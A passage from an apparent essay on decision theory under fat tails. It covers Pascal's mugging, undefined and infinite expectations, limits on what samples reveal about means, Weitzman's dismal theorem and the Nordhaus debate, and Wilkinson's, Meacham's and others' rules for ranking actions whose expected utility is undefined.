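Kokotajlo takes P(B) to be about e^(−10^66), or 10^(−4.3 × 10^65), a figure from Sean Carroll. He uses 1/2^(10^12) for P(E if B). His text says that the adventure contains about 10 bits of information, evidently a misprint for 10^12, since 10^12 bits at a million bits a second take about eleven and a half days, which suits an adventure of this length. The misprint doesn't affect the conclusion, because multiplying by P(E if B), about 10^(−3 × 10^11), adds only 3 × 10^11 to the size of an exponent of 4.3 × 10^65. The prior for the stranger's claim must have been above roughly 10^(−4.3 × 10^65).

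Kokotajlo's stranger promises to save N = 10^(10^(10^10)) lives. The exponent in N has ten billion and one digits, while the exponent in the limit on the prior has only 66. The prior is therefore far above 1/N, and the expected number of lives saved is astronomical.

Kokotajlo argues that having a body and an evolutionary history does not rule out being a Boltzmann brain, because an entire star system could form by chance, with a probability of perhaps e^(−10^100). The table adds a simpler rival explanation, a hallucination that produces the adventure's 10^12 bits at random, and gives it an illustrative prior of one in a billion.

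| Explanation less likely than the stranger's claim after the adventure | Its prior | The claim's prior must exceed about |
|---|---|---|
| Random hallucination | 10^−9 | 10^(−3 × 10^11) |
| Boltzmann brain | 10^(−4.3 × 10^65) | 10^(−4.3 × 10^65) |
| Boltzmann star system | 10^(−4.3 × 10^99) | 10^(−4.3 × 10^99) |

All three limits are above one in a googolplex, so the argument works for a promise of a googolplex lives too.

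Yudkowsky considers a similar argument in *Pascal's Muggle*. The stranger argues that Yudkowsky's prior must be at least 10^(−10^26), because a hole in the sky would persuade him and no human experience could shift the odds by more than 10^(10^26) to 1. Yudkowsky replies that only seeing such evidence, rather than imagining it, would make him revise his prior. He admits that this is incoherent but thinks it acceptable for someone with limited reasoning ability. The incoherence matters because, under Bayes' rule, a person's present probability is the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. So a person who knows that an adventure would persuade them, and who gives the adventure some chance of happening, should already give the stranger's claim some probability.

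A Muggle can coherently answer Kokotajlo. The adventure is strong evidence that the stranger has extraordinary powers, but it is very little evidence about whether he will save 10^(10^(10^10)) people. The Muggle can believe in the portals and still think this promise is less likely to be true than the Boltzmann-brain hypothesis. Kokotajlo allows for someone who would hold this view even after a lifetime of such adventures, which sounds less absurd if the person doubts only the number of people the stranger will save.

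The answer works only if the chance that the stranger keeps his promise, given that he has the powers, also falls roughly in proportion to 1/N. Suppose he has kept every other promise, and the Muggle gives him one chance in a trillion of keeping this one. A factor of a trillion hardly changes an exponent of 4.3 × 10^65, so Kokotajlo's conclusion follows again. The Muggle therefore needs the leverage penalty, and the dispute depends on whether the counting argument for that penalty is sound.

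### One claim and an endless sequence

A single claim about a finite benefit cannot make an expectation undefined, however large the benefit. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a googolplex lives is worth 10^(10^100 − 3) lives in expectation. This outweighs every ordinary consideration, but the recommendation to pay the mugger is still definite. Only endless sequences of possible gains and losses can leave the expectation undefined, and a person may give these some probability without ever meeting a mugger.

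Someone can refuse every mugger and still have an undefined expectation. Suppose that for each k = 1, 2, 3, …, a person assigns probability 1/(2,000 × k × 2^k) to a stranger being able to save exactly 2^k lives. Each possibility has an expected value of 1/(2,000k) of a life, which is less than the 1/1,400 of a life that five dollars can save elsewhere, so the person rejects every promise of a particular size. But the expected gains add up to 1/2,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. If the person also assigns the same probabilities to losses of the same sizes, the expectation is undefined.

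The prior proportional to 1/n² has the same weakness. Under this prior, each larger promise has a lower expected value than the last, but the tail exponent is 1, so the expected number of lives is still infinite.

Combining the leverage penalty with a simplicity prior avoids this. Suppose the k-th possible world has simplicity weight w_k, and one person in it controls the fate of all N_k inhabitants. The chance of being that person is 1/N_k, so the world contributes w_k × (1/N_k) × N_k = w_k to the expected number of lives. The weights add up to at most 1, so the total is at most one life, however fast the populations grow. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply because N_k can grow faster than any computable function, and the probabilities then have no computable lower bound.

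## Whether finite evidence can create or remove an undefined expectation

If someone's expected utility is finite, for example because they apply a leverage penalty, no finite evidence can make it infinite or undefined. Evidence can sometimes remove an infinite expectation, depending on how the evidence's likelihood changes as outcomes become more extreme. Very weak evidence can therefore remove an infinite expectation even when overwhelming evidence of another kind would not.

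### What evidence can do to a finite expectation

Let |U| be the size of an action's utility, ignoring the sign, and let E be some evidence with a prior probability P(E) above zero. After someone sees E, the expectation of |U| is

(the sum of |u| × P(U = u and E) over all outcomes u) ÷ P(E).

The chance that U equals u and E also occurs is at most the chance that U equals u. The sum is therefore no larger than the old expectation of |U|, so

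new expectation of |U| ≤ old expectation of |U| ÷ P(E).

A ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of paying a million units has an expected value of 1. Seeing it win raises the expected value to a million, which is the limit. Evidence usually raises an expected value by less than the limit allows. For example, the power law with a tail exponent of 2 has a mean of 2, and its outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 1,000. Learning that the outcome exceeds 1,000 raises the mean to 2,000, although the limit is two million.

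Evidence with a prior probability of 1/2^b has b bits of surprise and can multiply a finite expectation by at most 2^b. Bits of surprise differ from bits of evidence, which compare the evidence's probability under two hypotheses. A record of 332 coin flips has 332 bits of surprise, so it can multiply a finite expectation by at most about a googol. The 2^b limit also applies to a lifetime of observations, which together count as one long piece of evidence.

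The proof also works for gains and losses separately, so if the expected losses are finite, no finite evidence can make them infinite. Evidence can therefore change an undefined expectation to plus infinity or to a finite number, but it can't change either of those to an undefined expectation.

An endless record of data usually has a prior probability of zero, so we can't divide by it. But a person's present expectation of |U| is the average of the expectations they might have after seeing the data. If this average is finite, the person must assign probability one to the expectation staying finite, even after endless data. They must also assign a probability of at most one in 1,000 to it ever reaching 1,000 times its starting value.

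A result that holds with probability one can still have exceptions. Suppose someone knows that an outcome follows a power law but is unsure of its tail exponent a, and gives a the density 2(a − 1) between 1 and 2. The mean for a given a is a/(a − 1), which averages to 3 over this density. Infinitely many observations could indicate that a is exactly 1, in which case the mean is infinite. But the person gave that value a probability of zero, and no finite set of data can raise that probability.

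### All the evidence or none

The same holds for every chance hypothesis with an infinite expectation of |U|. If a person gives one a probability p above zero, their overall expectation of |U| is at least p times infinity, so it is infinite before they see any evidence. A person with a finite expectation must therefore give zero probability to every such hypothesis, and to all of them together, and finite evidence will not raise that probability above zero.

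Belief in such a hypothesis can still change gradually. A person who thinks there is one chance in 10^30 that a Pasadena game is real needs about 100 bits of evidence to reach even odds, but their expected utility is undefined from the start and remains undefined as the evidence comes in.

The recent signs that dark energy may be changing therefore don't make anyone's expectation newly undefined, though they do make it more probable that the number of settlements can grow without limit. Anyone who gave some probability to a version of Wilkinson's model with infinite expected gains and losses already had an undefined expectation, and those who gave all such versions zero probability must continue to do so.

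Giving zero probability to every hypothesis with an infinite expectation does not guarantee a finite overall expectation, because a mixture of hypotheses with finite expectations can still have an infinite one. The theorem also assumes that the person keeps the same prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. Someone who has never thought of the Pasadena game may read about it and decide to give it one chance in a trillion. This changes their prior, and it can change their expectation from finite to undefined.

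### Evidence that removes an infinite expectation

Under Bayes' rule, an infinite expectation becomes finite if the likelihood of the evidence falls fast enough as the outcomes grow.

Suppose someone plays the St Petersburg game in a room where an alarm has a 1 percent chance of going off at each flip, and a listener outside hears no alarm. If the game took n flips, the probability of silence was 0.99^n. Before this evidence, each possible length of the game contributed 1 to the expected value, so the sum was infinite. The contributions are now proportional to 0.99, 0.99², 0.99³ and so on, which add up to 99. Dividing by the overall probability of silence, about 0.98, gives an expected value of 101. The silence carried only about 0.03 bits of surprise.

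Now suppose a witness tells the listener that the prize was below a million. If the prize was actually larger, the witness had one chance in a googol of saying this by mistake, regardless of the prize's size. This is overwhelming evidence against each large prize, but it reduces all their contributions to the expectation by the same factor. Each still adds about 10^−100, and there are infinitely many such prizes, so the expectation is still infinite.

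The same thing happens if the alarm might be faulty. If there is one chance in a billion that it was broken from the start, the probability of silence never falls below one in a billion, however long the game lasted. Each possible length then adds at least 10^−9, so the sum is infinite again. In de Blanc's theorem about simplicity priors, finite observation does not remove the problem because the hypotheses that cause it predict all the observations perfectly.

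No experiment with finitely many possible results can be guaranteed to remove an infinite expectation. The present expectation is the average of the expectations after each result, and an average of finitely many finite numbers is finite, so at least one result must leave the expectation infinite. In the alarm example, the expectation stays infinite if the alarm goes off, which has a 2 percent chance of happening, because the alarm is more likely to go off in longer games.

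### An unknown risk of extinction

Survival is evidence about the risk of extinction, but it does not remove an infinite expectation that comes from very low risks. Suppose a settlement's yearly risk of extinction, r, is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If r were known, the expected survival time would be 1/r years, but the average of 1/r over all possible risks is infinite, as it was for the gap between birth and death rates in the settlement model.

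If the settlement survives for T years, the likelihood of this is (1 − r)^T, which is close to 1 when r is close to 0. The chance of surviving m more years is

(T + 1)/(T + m + 1).

The expected number of further years is the sum of these chances over all m, and this sum is infinite for every T. After 1,000 years, the settlement has about an even chance of lasting another 1,000 years and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million.

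This resembles Lindy's law, the rule that the expected remaining life of something like a technology is proportional to its age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the rule to detectable emissions from alien technology, shows that the rule holds only if the density of lifetimes L falls faster than 1/L². In the settlement example, the density falls like 1/L², which is just too slow. The median remaining life still rises in step with the settlement's age, but the mean is always infinite.

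Seeing another settlement die out can make the expectation finite. Suppose we observe comparable settlements for n case-years (one case-year is one settlement observed for one year), and one of them dies out. The likelihood is proportional to r(1 − r)^(n−1). The factor of r cancels the 1/r in the expected survival time, which becomes n + 1 years.

| Evidence | Chance of 1,000 more years | Chance of a million more years | Expected survival in years |
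|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1 in a million | infinite |
| No extinctions in 1,000 case-years | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | infinite |
| One extinction in 1,000 case-years | 25% | 1 in a million | 1,001 |
| Ten extinctions in 1,000 case-years | 0.05% | 1 in 10^33 | 100 |

With a uniform prior, every possible number of extinctions in 1,000 case-years is equally probable beforehand. Seeing one extinction is therefore no more surprising than seeing none, but it makes the expectation finite, while seeing none does not.

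The tail exponent of the survival time is 1 after no observed extinctions, and each observed extinction adds 1 to it. If the value of a future grows with the square of its length, it takes two extinctions to make the expected value finite. If value grows by 1 percent a year without limit, no number of extinctions makes it finite, because the expected value is infinite whenever the yearly risk is below about 1 percent, and no finite record reduces the probability of such a low risk to zero.

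All this assumes that the other settlements face the same risk as ours. Suppose there is one chance in a million that they don't, and that our own risk is then a separate number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Our expected survival time is infinite on that hypothesis, so it is infinite overall. Observing more settlements doesn't make it finite, because everything that happens elsewhere is equally probable on both hypotheses. Our own long survival can even make it more likely that our risk is separate. If there was one extinction in 1,000 case-years elsewhere and we then survived for a billion years, the odds that our risk is separate would become about 1,000 times higher.

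The expectation is finite only if a person is certain that the cases are comparable, or believes that very low risks are improbable enough even if the cases are not comparable.

### What a sample can show about a mean

Much larger samples would not solve this problem without assumptions about the tail. Bahadur and Savage proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (1956) that no finite sample gives a useful test of the mean when the class of possible distributions is rich enough. Catherine Chen's *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (2023) gives three conditions for a class to be rich enough. Every distribution in it has a finite mean, every number is the mean of some distribution in it, and any mixture of two of its distributions also belongs to it.

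The theorem shows that no test of whether the mean is zero can both rarely reject zero when the mean is zero and often reject it when the mean is something else. If a test rejects zero at most 5 percent of the time for every distribution in the class with mean zero, it also rejects zero at most 5 percent of the time when the mean is a million. Ignoring the data and rejecting zero at random 5 percent of the time would work as well.

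The proof works by mixing in a rare component. Suppose a quantity always lies between −1 and 1 and has a mean of zero, and is then changed so that, with probability one in a million, it is 10^12 instead. The mean is now a million. But a sample of 1,000 observations has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the new component, since 0.999999^1,000 is about 0.999, and the data then have the same distribution as before. A test that rejects a mean of zero at most 5 percent of the time for the original quantity therefore rejects it at most about 5.1 percent of the time for the new one. A sample of a million observations would include this component 63 percent of the time, but would miss a one-in-a-billion component 99.9 percent of the time. For any sample size, a component can be rare enough that the sample will probably miss it and extreme enough to give the mean any value.

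Rare components can also make a test reject a mean of zero when the mean is zero. Suppose a quantity is 0.000001 with probability 0.999999 and −0.999999 otherwise, so its mean is zero. In 99.9 percent of samples of 1,000 observations, every observation is 0.000001. Under the t-test, a standard test of a mean, such a sample counts as conclusive evidence that the mean is above zero.

Ranges of plausible values have the same problem. Chen's notes show that if a method's range contains the true mean at least 95 percent of the time for every distribution in the class, it also contains any other number at least 95 percent of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) concludes that when outcomes have no upper or lower limit, a method that works for every distribution cannot return ranges of finite length.

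The class contains only distributions with finite means, but the argument also applies to infinite means. If the rare component is a St Petersburg game, the mean becomes infinite, and 1,000 observations still miss that component 99.9 percent of the time. Data also cannot establish that a mean is infinite. Capping the prizes of a St Petersburg game at 2^40 makes its mean finite, but 1,000 plays have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of revealing the cap. Chen and Wang cite the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's related warning that every sample has a finite average, so a finite average is no reason to exclude a model with an infinite mean.

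*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) explains that knowing outcomes cannot fall below zero is enough to obtain lower limits on the mean, for example to show that average revenue exceeds some threshold. An unseen component can then only raise the mean. Useful upper limits are still impossible, because the component could raise the mean by any amount. Data on gains may therefore show that the expected gain is at least some number, but not that it is finite.

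To get a useful upper limit, a person has to know something about the tail in advance. For example, if the standard deviation is known to be at most 1, a component with probability p cannot shift the mean by more than about √p, so a one-in-a-million component can shift it by only 0.001. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) confirms that testing the mean is about as easy as for a bell curve when the standard deviation is known, but impossible when it is entirely unknown. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) reports that estimating the mean is also impossible without a known limit on some average, such as the average squared size. The two sides disagree about whether such a limit applies to the total value of the future.

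Bahadur and Savage's theorem concerns methods that must be guaranteed to work for every distribution in the class. Someone who starts with a prior does not need that guarantee and can reasonably believe that a far component is very improbable. But if the component would produce one observation in a million, 1,000 ordinary observations reduce the odds that it exists by only about 0.1 percent, so this belief must come almost entirely from the prior.

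### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed how this can affect a person who starts with a prior and updates it correctly. He considered a society deciding how much to give up now to be better off in about two centuries. Let C be future consumption, measured so that present consumption is 1. If the society's risk aversion is η, its utility is C^(1−η)/(1−η). A common choice is η = 2, which makes utility −1/C. Marginal utility, the value of a small extra unit of consumption, is then 1/C², so it quadruples when consumption halves. Expected marginal utility determines how much present consumption the society would give up for one extra unit in the future.

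Suppose the natural logarithm of C follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s. If s is known, expected marginal utility is e^(2s²), which is about 1.08 when s is 0.2 and 7.4 when s is 1. But the society does not know s. It starts with a prior proportional to 1/s^k, which has the same form in any unit of measurement, and updates it using n observations. For large s, the likelihood of these observations falls like 1/s^n, so the combined weight on large s falls only as a power of s. This is too slow to offset the growth of e^(2s²), so the average over all possible values of s is infinite for every finite n.

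The society's forecast for the logarithm of C looks like a bell curve near the centre, but its density falls only like a power law in the tails. Weitzman argues that uncertainty about the scale gives the forecast power-law tails for a very wide range of distributions, not just the bell curve. He calls this result the dismal theorem.

The infinity comes from the prior, and the observations do not remove it. They could not have created it, because that would contradict the theorem on conditioning. The expectation is infinite rather than undefined, because when η is 2, utility can never rise above zero, so only the expected losses are infinite and expected utility is minus infinity. For other utility functions, expected marginal utility can be infinite even when expected utility is finite. If utility is the logarithm of C, for example, expected utility is finite after a few observations, but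 expected marginal utility, the expectation of 1/C, is infinite.

The outcomes that make expected marginal utility infinite can be absurdly extreme. Suppose k is 1, η is 2, and the observations have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 10 observations, the contributions to expected marginal utility shrink as consumption falls to about 0.4 percent of today's level, then grow as it falls further. With 100 observations, they do not start to grow until consumption is about 10^−22 of today's level. If the world now consumes 100 trillion dollars a year, that would be about a millionth of a cent a year for the whole world.

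Weitzman cautions against taking the infinity literally. He puts a floor under consumption, derived from how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If η is 2 and the society values its survival at 100 times its annual consumption, the floor is about 1 percent of present consumption. At 1,000 times, it is about 0.1 percent. For any given floor, enough data brings expected marginal utility to its correct value. But however much data we have, a low enough floor makes expected marginal utility arbitrarily large, so the answer depends on the floor, which nobody knows how to set.

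A different prior can remove the infinity. Weitzman says the prior must fall faster than any power of s, and that the answer will then depend heavily on which prior is used. In the bell-curve case, even a prior that falls this fast may not be enough. An exponential prior, for example, cannot offset e^(2s²), so the expectation is still infinite.

### Nordhaus's reply and later assessments

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem applies less widely than Weitzman suggested, because its conditions do not hold in many uncertain situations. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objects first to the utility function. If the loss from zero consumption is infinite, a society should spend 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid that has one chance in 10^1,000,000 of destroying it. Real societies accept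 tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. A utility function with a finite value at zero consumption would not require such spending.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answers that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his own models. If its behaviour at very low consumption is unreliable, so are policy recommendations that depend on it. He adds that he cares much more about the underlying ideas than the particular mathematics he used to express them.

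Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews the debate and concludes that only the objection to the utility function holds up. Other utility functions give finite answers even with fat tails. But someone still has to decide how bad a catastrophe would be for society as a whole, and bounded individual utilities do not settle this. Millner shows that when a society combines the preferences of different people, its overall utility can lack a lower limit even if each person's utility has one. The most risk-averse people can then dominate the result, even if they are a tiny share of the population.

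Nordhaus also doubts that the tail is fat enough. He collected output figures for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, which gave 6,543 overlapping ten-year periods. Output fell by more than half in 1.1 percent of them. For the whole sample of economic disasters, he estimated a tail exponent of about 4.2. He says that even with an exponent of 3, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

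This margin is smaller than it looks. Nordhaus got his threshold of 4 by treating 3 as the exponent of the density. But he estimated his exponents from the probability of falling below a given level, and for exponents of that kind the threshold equals the exponent. For the largest collapses, his estimates were only about 2.3, with standard errors of 0.43 and 0.75, so a risk aversion of 2 is not safely below the threshold. Bahadur and Savage's result also implies that a few thousand observations of national economies provide almost no information about a one-in-a-million global collapse.

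Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagree about how likely extreme warming is. Weitzman combined 22 published studies with an estimate of additional feedbacks, such as methane from thawing permafrost. He put the chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming at about 5 percent. Nordhaus objects that averaging the upper limits of separate studies exaggerates the uncertainty, because independent studies together are more informative than any one alone. Weitzman replies that the studies are more like rival models than repeated measurements, and that even a 2 percent chance would be disturbing.

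Nordhaus also argues from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data that doubling carbon dioxide cannot cause much more than 12°C of warming, which would cut off the tail of the warming distribution. Millner agrees that physics may limit warming within any given period. But a limit on temperature does not limit the damage. If risk aversion is 1 or more and consumption would reach zero at some temperature below the limit, any positive chance of reaching that temperature makes expected utility minus infinity.

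Some studies try to measure how much the tail matters in practice. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put fat-tailed distributions into a climate-economics model. Its welfare estimates depended strongly on extreme outcomes, but the discount rate still mattered under some plausible assumptions. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis is appropriate.

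Even if the theorem applies, it may not determine what a society should do. An infinite expected marginal utility means that the society should transfer some consumption to the future, but not necessarily all of it. Suppose it can transfer 1 percent of its present consumption with certainty. Future consumption then can't fall below 0.01, so marginal utility can't exceed 10,000 when η is 2, and the expectation is finite. Millner credits this objection to John Horowitz and Andreas Lange and to Larry Karp, but doubts that any climate policy can guarantee such a transfer. If catastrophe remains possible under every policy and the tails are fat enough, expected utility is minus infinity whatever the society does.

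Nordhaus points out that this need not prevent a choice. If no policy can stop the worst asteroids, they don't affect which policy is best, however bad they would be. The part of the loss that is the same under every policy can cancel out when the society compares policies.

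## Comparing actions when expected utility is undefined

If every available action has an undefined expected utility, expected utility theory cannot rank them. A stronger rule might, but the usual axioms do not include one. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover, 2008) reports Terrence Fine's proof that those axioms are consistent with any finite values for the St Petersburg, Pasadena and Altadena games. A person could even value Pasadena above Altadena without violating the axioms, although Altadena always pays 1 unit more. Hájek and Nover conclude that decision theory needs new axioms. Other philosophers have proposed rules that agree with expected utility where it exists and also rank some actions where it does not.

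### Five test cases

Wilkinson tests such rules on five choices. In each, the value of the far future follows the Aquila game, the distribution from his settlement model, or a skewed version of it.

- **No change.** Someone chooses between two breakfast cereals and has no evidence that either affects the far future. The two should be equally good.
- **Improving the present.** Someone can save a child's life, which adds the same benefit to every outcome. Saving the child should be better.
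- **Improving the future.** A political campaign makes it slightly more likely that the far future, if there is one, will be good. Campaigning should be better.
- **Reducing extinction risk.** An action raises the chance that anyone survives to have a far future, and extinction has a value of 0. The action should be better if the future leans toward the good, worse if it leans toward the bad, and neutral if the two balance.
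- **Several changes at once.** An action has at least two of these effects. For example, money spent on lobbying for better institutions cannot also help the poor today.

The right answer in the last case is often unclear, but Wilkinson thinks a theory has to give one, because many real attempts to influence the future are like that case.

Two numbers, g and h, describe the tails in all five cases. For large v, the chance of a total above v is about g/√v, and the chance of a total below −v is about h/√v. In the examples that follow, g and h sum to 1 if survival is certain, so a future with a 55 percent chance of being good has g = 0.55 and h = 0.45. If the chance of survival is one half, both numbers are half as large.

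*No expectations* (Colyvan 2006) argues that dominance reasoning can largely take the place of expected utility when it is undefined. Under stochastic dominance, one action is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of utility, and a higher chance of reaching some. Together with the rule that actions offering the same chances are equally good, this decides the first three cases. It does not decide the fourth, because a better chance of survival raises both g and h, making both very good and very bad futures more likely. A footnote in Wilkinson's paper mistakenly treats dominance as settling this case too.

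### Relative expectation

Colyvan later proposed relative expectation theory, which averages the difference in utility between two actions instead of averaging each action's utility separately. In its original form, the theory multiplies the difference in each possible state by the probability of that state and adds up the results. Altadena pays 1 unit more than Pasadena no matter which flip is the first to land heads, so its relative expectation over Pasadena is 1.

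This works only if the two games use the same coin. Meacham (2019), in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, points out that with separate coins, any result of one game can occur with any result of the other. The differences then have infinite positive and negative parts, so the theory gives no ranking, even though each game's prizes and their probabilities are unchanged.

Meacham therefore lines up each action's outcomes from worst to best and compares those at the same position, or quantile. The comparison sets median against median, and the outcome that one action has a 10 percent chance of exceeding against the corresponding outcome of the other. If v_A(P) is the outcome a fraction P of the way along action A's distribution, the relative expectation of A over B is

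RE(A, B) = ∫₀¹ (v_A(P) − v_B(P)) dP.

The formula again makes Altadena 1 unit better than Pasadena, even when the two games use separate coins. It also gives the right answers in the first three test cases, because the cereals differ by 0 at every quantile, saving the child adds the same benefit at every quantile, and the campaign improves every quantile.

The theory cannot rank actions that reduce extinction risk. The action with the better chance of survival is far ahead at the top quantiles and far behind at the bottom ones, and both differences have infinite totals, so the relative expectation is undefined. Wilkinson says that the theory also cannot rank actions that have several effects. That is true of many such actions, but an action that raises g and lowers h has a relative expectation of plus infinity, so the theory does rank it.

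Comparing quantiles has an odd consequence even for the St Petersburg game. Suppose a player can take the prize or flip another fair coin for double or nothing. A player who flips whatever the prize has a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. This matches the original game, except that the player has a 1/2 chance of 0 instead of 2. Always flipping is therefore worse by 1 unit, although each flip is a fair bet. Meacham accepts this. He thinks it would be stranger for two actions with the same chances of the same utilities to differ in value, and concludes that principles about fair bets hold only in finite cases.

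### Weak expectation

Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, values a game by what it pays on average over many plays. A game has a weak expectation w if, for any margin e > 0,

P(the average of n plays is within e of w) → 1 as n → ∞.

The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2 because the average payoff over a long series of plays is very likely to be close to ln 2 but is not certain to settle there. The chance of a payoff larger than u, multiplied by u, shrinks to zero as u grows, so a single enormous payoff is unlikely to dominate the average. The contributions from payoffs between −u and u also add up to nearly ln 2 when u is large. In an endless series of plays, however, rare payoffs keep moving the average arbitrarily far from ln 2, although this becomes less and less likely at any given point.

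*Expectations and choiceworthiness* (Alexander 2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor guide to the value of a single play. This matters for the far future, which happens only once. *Making Do Without Expectations* (Bartha 2016) proves that some similar gambles have no weak expectation.

The Aquila game is one of them, so weak expectation decides none of the five cases. Its tail exponent is 1/2, so the total of n plays grows roughly as n², and the average of a hundred plays is about a hundred times as spread out as one play. Wilkinson says that the average of many plays would be as spread out as a single play, which is true of the Agnesi game but not of the Aquila game.

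### Cutting off both tails

In 2014 Easwaran proposed a stronger measure, principal value. It leaves out outcomes above n or below −n, takes the expected utility of the rest, and finds the limit as n grows. The Pasadena game again gets ln 2, and the Agnesi and Aquila games both get 0 because their gains and losses cancel at every cut-off. For some other games, adding the same amount to every payoff changes whether the limit exists, so the result would depend on where the utility scale has its zero. Easwaran excludes these games with a condition called stability.

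Wilkinson instead cuts off equal amounts of probability. His invariant value ignores the best and worst fractions ε of the distribution and takes the limit as ε shrinks:

IV(A) = the limit, as ε → 0, of ∫ from ε to 1 − ε of v_A(P) dP.

The Aquila game again gets 0, and adding a benefit s to every outcome raises this to s. But a game that leans toward good futures has a principal value and an invariant value of plus infinity, however slight the lean. Neither measure can therefore rank two games that both lean toward the good, or show that saving a child improves one of them. Wilkinson solves this by combining the cut-off with relative expectation:

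IV*(A, B) = the limit, as ε → 0, of ∫ from ε to 1 − ε of (v_A(P) − v_B(P)) dP.

All five cases follow from this formula. An action has a small chance δ of an outcome above about (g/δ)², so the part of the good tail that remains after the cut contributes about g²/ε. The bad tail contributes about −h²/ε. The action with the larger g² − h² therefore ranks higher, and ordinary benefits matter only when g² − h² is the same for both actions.

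| Rule | No change | Improving the present | Improving the future | Reducing extinction risk | Several changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | yes | yes | yes | no | sometimes |
| Relative expectation | yes | yes | yes | no | sometimes |
| Weak expectation | no | no | no | no | no |
| Principal or invariant value of each action | yes | if balanced | sometimes | if balanced | sometimes |
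| Relative invariant value | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

"If balanced" means that the rule works only when good and bad futures are equally likely.

Meacham's own final theory also compares quantiles, but ignores differences larger than n and lets n grow. It too favours the larger g² − h² in these cases. He adds a rule for comparisons that never settle on one number. His example is a Pasadena game with the signs of the payoffs changed so that the running total keeps moving between 1 and 2. This game has no exact value, but he ranks it above doing nothing because the total stays above 0.

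### Arbitrariness and independence

An obvious objection to invariant value is that we don't have to cut the same amount of probability from both tails. The balanced Aquila game has a value of plus infinity if we cut twice as much from the bad tail as from the good one, and minus infinity if we do the opposite. Wilkinson replies that only the equal cut gives every symmetric gamble the value at its centre, and that anyone attracted to expected value should want this.

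The reply rules out lopsided cuts, but it doesn't show that we should cut by probability rather than by the size of the outcome. Both methods give the right centre for the Aquila game, but they can give different answers for other choices. Suppose two plans differ both in the chance that people survive and in the chance that the future is good if they do.

| | Chance of survival | Chance of a good future, given survival | g | h | g² − h² | g − h |
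|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 50% | 55% | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.0250 | 0.050 |
| Plan B | 40% | 57% | 0.228 | 0.172 | 0.0224 | 0.056 |

Relative invariant value ranks Plan A higher because it has the larger g² − h². If we cut both plans at outcomes of size n, the good tail contributes g√n and the bad tail −h√n. Plan B then ranks higher because it has the larger g − h.

The same plans illustrate a second objection, that relative invariant value violates the independence axiom. The axiom requires that if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds. Suppose a fair coin will determine whether the chosen plan goes ahead. If it lands tails, people are certain to survive and face a balanced Aquila game, whichever plan they chose. g² − h² is then 0.01875 for Plan A and 0.0196 for Plan B, so relative invariant value now favours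 Plan B, although the coin adds the same possibility to both.

Wilkinson accepts that his theory violates independence. He replies that any theory for such gambles must violate either independence or another very plausible condition, a result he attributes to his earlier paper, *Flummoxing expectations* (2024). He thinks the violation may even be a merit. Given that result, we can't demand a theory that satisfies every plausible condition, but someone who finds independence more compelling than the other conditions could still prefer a different theory.

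### The long future outranks the present

Wilkinson concludes from his theory that if the future leans toward the good, any increase in that lean, or in the chance of survival, is better than any finite benefit in the present. This holds however small the increase is and however many people the present benefit would help.

For example, suppose survival is certain and a campaign raises the chance of a good future from 55 percent by one part in ten billion. This increases g² − h² by 2 × 10^−10, so the campaign's advantage is about 2 × 10^−10/ε. The advantage exceeds a present benefit of eight billion units once ε is below 2.5 × 10^−20, at which point the calculation includes outcomes of about 5 × 10^38 units. As ε shrinks further, the advantage grows without limit.

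Wilkinson suspects that no faithful extension of expected value can avoid this, because the difference between the two options resembles a St Petersburg game. The preference doesn't depend on infinite value either. If total value is limited to 10^54 units in either direction, the campaign is still worth about 4 × 10^17 units. The heavy tails make the far future dominate even with this limit, and its dominance becomes absolute without it.

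The same reasoning applies to harm. An action that makes a good future less likely by one part in 10^30 is worse than any finite loss today. The choice between two cereals is a tie only if the evidence is exactly balanced, because the faintest reason to think one is better for the far future would outweigh every other consideration. Wilkinson does not claim that real choices must work this way, since the true distribution might have a defined expectation, or might be so complicated that even relative invariant value cannot rank actions.

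### Infinities of different sizes

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, still gives each action its own value, but replaces the single value "plus infinity" with many infinite numbers. These numbers are hyperreals, which extend the real numbers. The hyperreal ω corresponds to the endless sequence 1, 2, 3, …, and 2ω to 2, 4, 6, …. Ord values an infinite sum at the hyperreal that corresponds to its sequence of running totals. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, so its value is ω, and the value of 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω.

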